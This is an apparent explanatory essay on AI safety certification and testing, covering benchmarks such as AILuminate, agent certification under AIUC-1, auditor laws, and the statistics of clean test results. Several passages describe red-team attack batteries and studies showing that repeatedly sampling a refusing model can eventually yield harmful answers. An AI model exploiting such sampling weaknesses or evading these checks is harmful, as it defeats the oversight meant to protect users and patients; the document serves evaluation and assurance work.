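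The standard lets whoever runs the assessment choose the questions, so two services that both score 90% may have taken different tests. After an important model update, the provider must organise another assessment in-house, but the standard does not define "important". The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

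MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, wrote one set of questions for all chatbots. Its AILuminate benchmark has over 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, and the models had no advance knowledge of the prompts, according to KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate*. The hazards include unqualified medical advice (SiliconANGLE, 2024). A grading program built from several safety models classifies each reply as violating the rules or not.

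The system then gets one of five grades. "Excellent" requires fewer than 0.1% violating replies. The other four grades compare the system with a reference system, which MLCommons built from the two safest of a group of small models that anyone can download. "Very Good" means less than half as many violations as the reference, "Good" means between half and 1.5 times as many, "Fair" means more than 1.5 and up to 3 times as many, and "Poor" means more than 3 times as many.

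Suppose, for illustration, that the reference system breaks the rules in 2% of its replies. A chatbot that breaks them in 1.8% is graded "Good". If MLCommons later rebuilt the reference from better models and its rate fell to 1%, the same chatbot would drop to "Fair" without having changed. The grade is therefore useful for choosing between chatbots of the same period, but much less useful for deciding whether any of them is safe enough for a hospital ward, because grades below "Excellent" don't correspond to a fixed failure rate.

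MLCommons' rules require a company that quotes one of its grades to give the language, the benchmark's full name and version, the system tested and the date on which the company looked up the result. A statement in this form is close to a plain record of a past result, and it includes no assurance about future use.

The first version of MLCommons' benchmark tested only single exchanges in English, according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). It could therefore miss harm that develops over a conversation, such as when a nurse asks follow-up questions about a dose. MLCommons also left out hazards that need a longer context, such as bias.

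### Tests of agents and finished applications

An AI agent can issue a refund or change a patient's record, so testers have to check its actions as well as its words. AIUC-1 is a standard for agents, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that combines certification with insurance. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) lists the six areas it covers: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Sigman works for Schellman, an audit firm that assesses clients against the standard. Each assessment covers a specific agent in a specific deployment, which is the level that matters to a hospital.

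Certification typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first compares the client's policies and safeguards with the standard and helps the client close any gaps. It then attacks the agent with test scenarios to see whether the agent invents facts, leaks data, misuses its tools or produces harmful content. The last step is an audit of all the evidence. According to Schellman (2026), AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the audit evidence and reports on it. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that became an AIUC-1 assessor in November, says auditors also review the agent's production code, configuration and logs.

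The battery included more than 5,000 simulated attacks for ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). But neither Schellman's announcement nor that of Fieldguide (2026), a certified maker of auditing software, gives the share of attacks that an agent must withstand. A buyer therefore needs to ask how many attacks the agent resisted and what happened in the others.

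AIUC-1 repeats its tests unusually often. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from the customer-service AI vendor Fin, explains that a certificate lasts 12 months, but only if testing takes place at least every three months. This gives some protection against changes to a system after its assessment, but a vendor that replaced its model the day after a test could still run the new one for almost three months before the next test.

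AIUC recommends reassessment after any important change, such as a new model version, different instructions or data sources, wider permissions, more users or a serious incident. It adds that the assessor can usually retest only the parts a change affects. Both points come from AIUC's *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The advice concerns AI in finance, not the rules of AIUC's own certificate, but a hospital could put the same list of changes in its contract with the vendor.

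Some companies claim much more for an AIUC-1 certificate than others. CompliancePoint, a compliance consultancy, says in *What is AIUC-1* that the certificate shows an organisation takes AI governance seriously and has put controls in place and tested them. In Fieldguide's announcement, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani says auditors can "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy for enterprises, at scale".

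AIUC was more careful when it wrote to the Financial Stability Board. It said that the institution using an agent, not the assessor, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also recommended that the written conclusion for a high-risk deployment name the exact system assessed, the evidence, the limitations, the remaining risks and the conditions of approval. A pharmacist could learn much more from such a document than from the phrase "safe to deploy", which leaves out the ward, the volume of use and the harm an error can do.

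The British Standards Institution (BSI) also tests finished applications. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three assessments that BSI announced on 14 October 2026. One measures how well applications such as chatbots and summarisation tools perform. Its tests can cover correctness, factual accuracy, relevance, toxicity and summary quality, and they include the customer's own data, instructions and safeguards.

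The customer receives an independent evaluation of the results, with strengths and areas for improvement. Biometric Update mentions neither a common pass mark nor a certificate for this assessment. Without these, it is harder to compare two vendors quickly, but a hospital could ask for their evaluations and apply its own threshold.

### Certificates for procedures, documents and testers

BSI issues a certificate and its "Mark of Trust" for its risk management assessment. This assessment examines how well a company identifies and controls the risks of a particular AI product, using NIST's risk management framework and ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk. BSI's assessment of how often an application answers correctly ends in an evaluation rather than a certificate. Someone who sees only the mark on a vendor's website could easily assume that it was awarded for accuracy.

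ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how organisations manage AI, sets no threshold for what a vendor's systems do. Sigman presents it as a companion to AIUC-1 because it covers the whole organisation, while AIUC-1 covers a particular agent. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) rated it strong on independent assurance and on coverage of a system's life cycle, but gave it the lowest score for evidence of real-world impact. They point out that a company could meet every requirement and still sell a product that benefits nobody.

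Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act carries more legal weight than these voluntary certificates. The Act lists high-risk uses, and some of these systems cannot be sold without an assessment by an outside body, while for others that assessment is optional. BSI's third new scheme covers outside assessment of biometric systems, including those that identify people at a distance or read their emotions. The assessor reviews the technical documentation, the provider's quality management and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and data. A provider that passes receives a certificate for the technical documentation and an attestation about the quality system.

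BSI cannot yet grant the formal certificate. Only organisations that a member state has designated, called notified bodies, can do so, and BSI is still working towards designation. Until then, its service helps companies prepare. The Dutch Accreditation Council accredited DEKRA, a German testing company, for the same biometric systems in March, but DEKRA has not announced designation either.

The EU has moved the deadline for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives 2 August 2028 as a second date for high-risk duties. A vendor that advertises "EU AI Act certification" in 2026 should therefore be able to say which body issued the certificate and under what authority.

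The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reported in May that the AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of Singapore's media and technology regulator, planned to start accrediting firms that test AI systems by the third quarter of the year. The foundation assesses a firm's technical competence against guidelines such as the regulator's Starter Kit, published in January. The kit sets out five main risks of applications built on language models, the tests for each risk and how to interpret the results. A firm must also be in good standing, financially sustainable and ready to operate.

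Accreditation supports a claim about the testers and leaves them free to design tests for each customer. Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing company Vulcan, told The Straits Times that many testers simply run public benchmarks or generic attacks against a client's system. He considers that a useful start but not enough, because a proper test depends on the application, its tools and data, and the threats it faces. Leung has a commercial interest in custom work, but his criticism still applies to any battery that uses the same questions for a hospital assistant and a shopping assistant.

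Developers of the most capable AI models also set capability thresholds. Each marks a level of dangerous ability, such as substantial help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, at which the developer has committed to stronger safeguards. Reaching one is a warning, unlike reaching the pass threshold for a certificate. The developer sets the threshold and decides whether its model has reached it, so this is a first-party assessment. A model that stays below every capability threshold can still recommend an adult dose for a child. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires certain developers to have safety frameworks and report safety incidents, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, but having a framework isn't certification.

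### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that regulate who may audit AI systems. Mondaq calls them the first such framework in the United States. Neither law requires companies that develop or use AI to undergo audits.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone in California from offering, selling or carrying out a "covered" AI audit without registering with a state agency. An audit is covered if it examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A hospital's private test of dosing accuracy would probably not be covered unless state law required the controls under test.

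Under independence rules, registered auditors may not take on an audit if a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to affect their judgment, and they may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. The report must describe its scope, results, limitations and remedies for any faults, and auditors must keep it for at least ten years.

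SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier for auditors, called independent verification organisations. To qualify, an auditor must show the agency that it has expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing metrics and methods to do so. Once designated, it must report every year on its methods and any funding that bears on its independence.

A developer that commissions an audit under SB 813 may gain some protection in court. If someone sues over harm caused by its model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but judges may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. This gives developers a reason to pay for audits that the law does not require, and to prefer an auditor who will find little wrong.

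An executive order of 18 September brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two different deadlines for opening the auditor register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The order also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to recommend whether verification organisations should work inside frontier AI companies and check their safety frameworks, and whether frontier models need a "kill switch" that the government can verify.

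Accountants are likely to do much of this work. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants in good standing as already meeting some of its requirements on independence and reporting. In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced a joint assurance certification with AIUC (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

### The case for independent certification

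Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue broadly for having outsiders certify AI. Like Cihon and colleagues, they start from buyers' lack of information, and they use an argument from the economist George Akerlof to show how this affects the market. If careful and careless vendors make the same promises, buyers discount all the promises, so careful vendors cannot charge more for their safety work and have little commercial reason to continue it.

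Publishing more information does not solve this, in their view. Vendors have a reason to keep quiet about their models' weaknesses, because regulators, competitors and people who might sue could use what they disclose against them. Buyers also cannot check what vendors publish. An independent certifier could see the weaknesses, confirm that the vendor had dealt with them and give buyers a result they can compare.

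Investors seem to have the same difficulty. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a survey of 56 people working in venture capital, of whom 73% thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small and records opinions, but it suggests some investors would welcome a signal they could trust.

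They also draw on certification in other industries. SOC 2, a voluntary audit standard for how service companies protect customer data, became almost compulsory once large customers began to demand it. An AI certificate could spread the same way if hospitals and government departments asked for it when buying AI systems. The green building scheme LEED has four levels, so a building can earn a certificate without being perfect, and its owner has a reason to improve it.

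Papakonstantinou and colleagues reviewed ten existing instruments, including laws, standards, a benchmark and a consumer label, and scored them from published documents. None received the top score for impact, and none required evidence that the system benefits the people it serves. They want certification to cover the deployed system together with its users and safeguards, to continue after release, and to measure benefits as well as harm, so a pass on a fixed battery would not satisfy them. For the hospital's assistant, evidence of benefit could be a fall in medication errors on the wards after staff began using it.

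Papakonstantinou and colleagues consider the objection that companies lack the means to produce such evidence. They answer that leading developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, so the main task is to standardise and check them. This is convincing for a basic certificate, but the higher levels would be harder because, as they say themselves, no mature, widely used set of metrics for benefit exists.

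Another objection is that regulation would be more legitimate than a voluntary certificate. The certificate's proponents reply that the two can work together, with certification helping buyers choose while legislators catch up. They point to Connecticut, whose governor signed a law in June 2026 setting up a pilot programme for independent verification organisations. They also accept that a certificate will change little if buyers keep choosing by price and convenience, so they want purchasing rules and insurance prices to take it into account.

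The examples from other industries show that buyers can come to rely on a label, but not whether an AI label would reduce harm. That depends on what the certifier checks and how strict it is.

### Would paid auditors compete on leniency?

An auditor that depends on its clients for income has a reason to please them. Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a market of paid AI auditors would repeat the failure of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

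Banks bundled loans into packages and paid credit rating agencies to rate the packages. An agency that refused to give the top rating, AAA, could lose the work to a more lenient competitor. The agencies had government approval, as California's verification organisations will, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival, while turning business away would have hurt them immediately. Scholl concludes that it would have made no sense for them to act differently.

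The threat of losing a licence or a reputation may not be enough to change this. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined $745,000, which Scholl calls insubstantial. Governments have also avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain.

He thinks AI buyers may be less help than buyers in other markets. Someone buying a building wants strict fire rules because it might burn down with them inside. A company buying an AI system might prefer a lightly supervised developer's system if it has better features, since much of the possible harm would fall on other people. The hospital is between these cases. It would face lawsuits and distressed staff after a fatal dosing error, but the patient would suffer most.

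Scholl's article is an opinion piece and his evidence comes from finance, so it doesn't show that AI auditors already lower their standards. But the incentive he describes exists wherever the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and it would be stronger where AI failures take years to appear.

A fixed battery gives a lenient laboratory little room to help its client if one body writes the questions, keeps them secret and sets the threshold. AILuminate comes close to this, because MLCommons controls both the prompts and the grading. China's method leaves more room, since an assessor can write easier questions and still report 90%. Under any scheme, a client may look for an assessor who will accept a narrow description of the system, such as one that excludes the children's ward.

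AIUC-1 separates the auditor from the body that runs the tests, which helps, but AIUC has several roles. It launched the standard, helps clients prepare, tests their agents and issues the certificates. It also accredits the auditors, and it watched Sensiba audit a customer-service platform before giving the firm full accreditation. AB 1405 would stop a registered auditor from evaluating its own earlier work, but only in audits of compliance with state law. A buyer could reasonably ask AIUC how it separates the staff who help a client from those who test the client's agent.

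Insurance may counter the pressure to make certificates easy to get. AIUC says ElevenLabs' test results enabled insurers to offer a policy covering its agents, including when an agent gives a customer wrong information. An insurer that has to pay for such errors has a reason to object if the certificates are too easy to get. This check works best for losses that appear quickly and lead to a claim. It offers less protection against harm that nobody traces back to the agent, or a disaster larger than the policy covers.

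Papakonstantinou and colleagues also propose that the certifier have no conflict of interest with the AI industry, publish its methods and any conflicts, and answer to independent oversight and governance in the public interest. They want regular reviews of whether different certifiers reach consistent results. A regulator could check consistency by sending the same assistant to several laboratories without telling them. If one laboratory passed systems that the others failed, the regulator would have evidence of leniency before any patient was harmed.

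Random assignment would go further by preventing the developer from choosing its auditor at all. Scholl notes that it was part of the proposed solution for credit ratings, but he points out that auditors who don't compete for clients lose the commercial reason to develop better tests. Supporters of verification organisations regard that incentive as one of the main benefits of a market. A regulator might keep some of that benefit by letting auditors compete to design the tests and then randomly assigning the firm that runs them, though it would need another way to pay for the design work.

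## How much a pass proves statistically

Suppose a laboratory puts 1,000 dosing questions to the hospital's assistant and finds no dangerous answer. The assistant's failure probability, the chance that a single use under stated conditions ends in a defined failure, may still be above zero. An assistant that gives a dangerous answer once in 2,000 questions on average would pass this test about 61% of the time. The laboratory can work out how high the failure probability could be before a clean result becomes very unlikely.

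### What a clean test rules out

If p is the failure probability, the chance that one trial is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

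*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

After 1,000 trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is 0.3%. If the vendor sells the same assistant to 25 hospitals, each with 2,000 conversations a day, a failure probability of 0.3% would mean 150 dangerous answers a day across all of them. The test result is compatible with that number and with zero.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit | Failures a day this allows, at 50,000 conversations |
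|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 15 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 |

Software can easily ask 300,000 questions, but someone has to mark the answers. At one minute each, that would take a pharmacist 5,000 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work.

The 95% describes the test method, not the chance that this particular assistant's failure probability is below 0.3%. That chance also depends on how good such assistants tend to be. If the true failure probability were exactly 0.3%, one such test in twenty would find no failures by luck. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula must be replaced with 4.6.

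Most batteries allow some errors, and each error raises the upper limit on the true error rate. The assistant that got 993 of 1,000 dosing questions right had an observed error rate of 0.7%, but its 95% upper limit is about 1.3%, so passing the 99% threshold did not show that its true error rate is below 1%. An assistant with a true error rate of 1.5% would pass the same test about 12% of the time.

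To show an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the laboratory could allow only four errors in 1,000 questions. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.7%, which meets the requirement, would then fail 83% of the time. With 10,000 questions, the laboratory could allow 83 errors, and the same assistant would fail only about 5% of the time.

Small samples weaken a pass most when a scheme divides its questions by type of risk. China's standard for generative AI services sets a minimum of 20 questions for some risks. Even if a service answers all 20 without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate for that risk is 14%.

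### What the bound assumes

The formula treats trials as independent. Suppose the 1,000 questions are 100 cases in ten wordings each, and the nurse's wording never affects whether the assistant gets a case right. The laboratory then has only 100 independent trials, and the upper limit is 3% instead of 0.3%.

The trials must also come from real use, in the same proportions. If 1% of the hospitals' conversations concern newborn babies and the battery includes none, the assistant could pass every trial and still fail all of those conversations. That would be 500 failures a day, more than three times what the bound seems to allow. A battery of unusually hard cases overestimates the failure rate, which is the safer error, as long as the cases are harder for the assistant and not just for people.

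Graders can also miss failures. If they notice only half of the dangerous answers, a clean result supports a limit of 6/n. The count also applies to only one version of the system, so if a vendor corrects a fault after question 600, the count restarts from zero.

A language model's answers to the same request also vary between trials, sometimes from safe to dangerous. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT to five small, openly available models with safety training. They first took one answer per request, with the model choosing the most likely next word at each step, and then 10,000 with the usual randomness.

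| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two of the models changed places in the safety ranking once the researchers took more than 1,000 answers per request. The researchers used a grading model to identify harmful answers, and over 10,000 answers even a rare grading mistake could produce a false alarm. Such mistakes can't explain all the results, because a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would have raised an alarm on about 63% of requests. For Olmo, only 17.9% of requests raised any alarm, true or false.

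The second column means that a request the model refused once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer, and that someone who keeps asking can get one. It doesn't mean that these models fail on most uses. A battery with one trial per question can estimate the average failure rate over many questions, but it provides very little information about any single question.

### Several tests and several attempts

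Even a scheme with three tests, for forgetting, transfer and consistency, will reject some sound systems. If a sound system passes each test 95% of the time, and the results are independent, the scheme wrongly rejects it 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). If the results are closely related, the figure falls towards 5%, and it cannot exceed 15% however they are related. With independent tests, a sound system would need a 98.3% chance of passing each one to keep wrongful rejections at 5%. Reaching that chance requires looser thresholds or more trials.

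Requiring a system to pass every test favors the public over vendors. If a system with one serious fault has a 5% chance of passing the test for that fault, requiring two more tests cannot raise its chance of being certified. But if the vendor can choose which result to show, extra tests make it more likely that a bad system will appear safe. If a bad system has a 5% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has a 14% chance of passing at least one, and the vendor can advertise that result without mentioning the others.

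Retries work in the same way. If a system that doesn't meet the requirement has a 10% chance of passing each independent attempt, its chance of failing the first five is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so it has a 41% chance of getting a certificate by the fifth. This can happen without cheating, because a vendor that sincerely believes its assistant is sound will put each failure down to bad luck and apply again.

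To keep the total chance of a false pass at 10% over five attempts, the scheme's operators would have to lower it to about 2.1% per attempt. They could also limit the number of attempts, or print on the certificate how many were made. These measures work only if the operators know about every attempt, including those at other laboratories and those the vendor made in private on a copy of the battery.

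The calculation assumes that each attempt uses fresh questions and that the assistant hasn't changed. Repeating the same questions makes luck less important, since much of the score will carry over, but the vendor could train on them. If the vendor improves the assistant between attempts, a later pass is better evidence than the calculation suggests, but the certifier will have trouble telling improvement from luck.

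### How many certified systems are unsafe

A hospital buying a certified assistant wants to know how likely a certified system is to be unsafe. The false-pass rate instead measures how likely an unsafe system is to be certified. To calculate the first probability from the second, the hospital needs the base rate, which is the share of unsafe systems among those that apply.

Imagine 1,000 applicants for a scheme that passes 95% of sound systems and 5% of unsafe ones:

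| Unsafe applicants | Unsafe systems certified | Sound systems certified | Share of certificates that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |
| 500 | 25 | 475 | 5% |
| 900 | 45 | 95 | 32% |

The test is equally good in every row. A test that rejects many sound systems increases the share of certificates that are false. If half of 1,000 applicants are unsafe, and 5% of the unsafe systems but only 17% of the sound ones pass, then 25 of the 110 certificates are false, or 23%. The 17% is the pass rate of the good assistant that was allowed at most four errors.

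*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) measured both quantities in one experiment. Its method certifies a set of training data for simulated robots rather than a finished system, but the same statistics apply to one. A scoring program ranks recorded robot runs from safest to least safe, and the method keeps the top-ranked runs. It then checks 200 randomly drawn runs to see which went over a safety budget. If the check is convincing enough, the method certifies that at most 25% of the selected runs are unsafe. Otherwise it issues no certificate. The method guarantees that no more than 10% of attempts end in a false certificate.

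Haroon and Fleming knew the true label of every run, so they could repeat the check 6,000 times per task with fresh draws and count the mistakes.

| Task | Attempts that gave a certificate | Attempts that gave a false certificate | Share of certificates that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| Walker2d | 49% | 0.2% | under 1% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |

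The guarantee held on all four tasks. HalfCheetah and PointGoal2 had the same rate of false certificates per attempt, but one in five certificates was false on HalfCheetah, compared with all 283 on PointGoal2. Every PointGoal2 certificate was false because no selection of that task's data met the 25% target.

The last column is the third divided by the second. If a scheme guarantees only that at most 5% of applications end in a false certificate, and it certifies 90% of applicants, at most 5.6% of its certificates are false. If it certifies 6% of applicants, up to 83% of its certificates could be false. For buyers, a low pass rate can therefore be a warning as well as a sign of rigour, because it can mean that hardly any applicant deserved to pass and the few that passed were lucky.

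Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting two figures with each certificate: an estimated certification rate and an upper limit on the chance that the certificate is false. In their tests, the limit was correct in all 24 cases where at least a tenth of attempts earned a certificate, but in only one of the 16 where certificates were rarer, which is where a buyer most needs a reliable limit. A certification body has an advantage over a single applicant because it can count and publish its own passes and refusals.

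They also tested the trained robots directly, which is closer to what a hospital would do. For a simulated ant, all 500 runs stayed within budget, so they put the chance of an over-budget run at no more than 0.5%, with 90% confidence. Those runs came from five separately trained copies, 100 from each, so the figure applies to a copy picked at random, and one copy could be worse than the others. A vendor that tests five versions of its assistant and adds up the clean answers has the same uncertainty about the version it sells.

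### A public failure rate, then a statistical check

Despite these complications, Levy and Perl make a good case in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) for building certification around a threshold. They argue that laws such as the EU AI Act require high-risk systems to be acceptably safe but give neither a number for acceptable risk nor a method for checking it. Developers fill the gap with process documents that contain no testable claim about how the system behaves. If the law doesn't set an acceptable failure rate, the developer ends up choosing one, perhaps without noticing.

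Levy and Perl's proposal has two stages. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of inputs it applies to, ε. For the hospital assistant, δ might be one dangerous answer in 100,000, and ε might cover the abbreviations, typing errors and missing punctuation found in real nurses' questions. They compare this choice to setting a speed limit, which means accepting some deaths in exchange for mobility.

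In the second stage, the developer shows by sampling that the upper limit on the system's failure rate is no higher than δ. Anyone with access to the system can repeat the sampling and confirm or refute the certificate. Because the method needs only inputs and outputs, including the system's confidence scores, a regulator can use it on a commercial model whose developer keeps the internals secret. After an update, the developer repeats the procedure with the same δ and ε. The number of samples a pass requires can be calculated in advance.

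This would let the pharmacist multiply δ by her hospital's volume of use to see how many failures the authority considers tolerable, and object if the number seems too high for her wards. It also moves the burden of proof from nurses, who tend to trust an automated answer when they are busy, to the developer.

Levy and Perl use two existing statistical tools for the second stage. The first, RoMA, works on one input at a time:

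1. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, all within ε.
2. It runs them through the system and records the highest confidence given to any wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and, if they don't, tries a mathematical transformation to make them fit.
4. From the fitted curve, it calculates the probability that an altered copy would push a wrong answer over a set confidence level.

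The second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of inputs from one category and averages the results. It then adds a safety margin using Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with a car that brakes when its camera detects a pedestrian. They borrow aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per operating hour, and divide it between three causes: glare, a scratched lens, and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. They weight each cause by how often a car encounters it, and the weighted failure probabilities must add up to no more than the limit, δ. The developer then samples pedestrian images that the system classifies correctly, alters them to imitate each problem, and runs gRoMA. The system fails if the upper limit on its failure probability is above δ, but the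 developer learns which conditions caused the failure, such as glare from a certain angle, and can retrain the system for them.

The example is an illustration and gives no test results or sample size. The developer would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images for Hoeffding's inequality to give a margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence. At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. The simpler method of counting trials without a failure would need 4.6 billion of them. Levy and Perl call Hoeffding's limits "notoriously conservative" and warn that sound systems may fail because of them.

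The example's limit is per hour of driving, but gRoMA calculates a probability per altered image, so someone has to specify how many images the car processes in an hour and how many mistakes in a row would prevent it from braking. The sample also includes only images that the system gets right before they are altered, so the result covers failures caused by glare or scratches but not a pedestrian the system misses in a clear image.

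Levy and Perl acknowledge further limits. The formal guarantee holds only if the scores fit a bell curve, and they often don't when language models receive text with typing errors. In one such test, RoMA's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answer, but an error of that size is 1.7 million times a limit of one in a billion. Random sampling can also miss a narrow set of inputs that cause a disaster. The certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or any input outside ε, and if the authority sets ε badly, the developer may get a precise guarantee about the wrong set of inputs.

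An authority could avoid most of these faults by keeping the two stages and changing the tools. For the hospital assistant, it could set δ at one in 100,000, collect a random sample of real questions, and require 300,000 trials with no dangerous answer. This test doesn't assume a normal distribution. It would be expensive, but a vendor with dozens of hospital customers could afford it, and the resulting certificate would give the pharmacist useful information.

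### Failure rates too low to test

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, concluded that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability software needs when a single failure could kill many people. Under the clean-trial formula, a limit of one failure in a billion hours requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years.

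Butler and Finelli considered two ways around this and rejected both. Reliability growth models use the pattern of failures during debugging to predict how rarely the corrected program will fail, but they also need excessive amounts of testing. Fault-tolerant designs run several separately written versions of a program, in the hope that they won't all fail together. If two versions each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Testing each version is feasible, but the calculation depends entirely on independence, and measuring joint failures directly would again take billions of hours. Two language models trained on much the same text could easily fail together, for example by misreading the same abbreviation.

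Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, looked at a wider range of evidence, including structural models of a system and informal arguments from good engineering practice. They found that combining several kinds of evidence can justify a stronger claim than any one kind alone, but not one strong enough for the most critical systems. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that science can justify "relatively modest".

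A clean test record gives only modest assurance. Suppose that before testing, the pharmacist considers every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n clean trials, she should put the chance that the next m are also clean at (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). After 1,000 clean trials, that gives about a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will be clean, and about a 2% chance for the first day of 50,000 conversations. She would probably start out more hopeful about a serious product, which would raise these figures. But the increase would come from her prior opinion, which the certificate would need other evidence to support.

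According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Aviation sets its one-in-a-billion target for the function and regulates how the software is written, with requirements that can be traced from design to finished code. Levy and Perl report that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified in this way. That record doesn't transfer easily to a neural network, because inspectors can't work out its behaviour from its weights as they can from a program's code. An AI developer who adopts aviation's target therefore lacks much of the evidence that supports it in aviation.

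A vendor can still do enough testing to support a threshold of one failure in 1,000 or one in 100,000. Those rates may be low enough for a wrong dose that a nurse is likely to notice, but not for a fault that gives thousands of patients the wrong dose on the same morning.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A pass-or-fail trial doesn't show how likely the assistant was to fail. Two questions may both get a safe answer even though the assistant had a one in 50 chance of failing on the first and a one in a billion chance on the second. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to predict failures in deployments far larger than the test.

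The method first estimates the probability p that the model gives a bad answer to each test question, either by asking the question many times and counting the bad answers or, when looking for one specific answer, by calculating its probability directly from the model. It then extrapolates how the highest probability grows as the number of questions increases. To do this, it calculates −ln(−ln p) for each question, takes the ten highest values and fits a straight line to them against the logarithm of the number of questions.

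Suppose, for example, that the worst question in a hundred has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of questions, the worst question in 10,000 has a failure probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A laboratory whose worst test question fails once in 10,000 tries can therefore predict that a deployment with 100,000 questions will include one that fails about once in 60 tries.

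Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on the company's 2024 Claude models. They generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings for this task, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, fitting a curve to all the requests rather than the worst ten, was off by a factor of about 250.

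Most of those tests checked for one exact sentence, which takes little compute but isn't very realistic. A smaller experiment sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. The total risk across all requests could also be high even when no single request was especially dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

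Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, but Angell and colleagues offer a way to use fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling, which needed 10 to 20 times as many samples.

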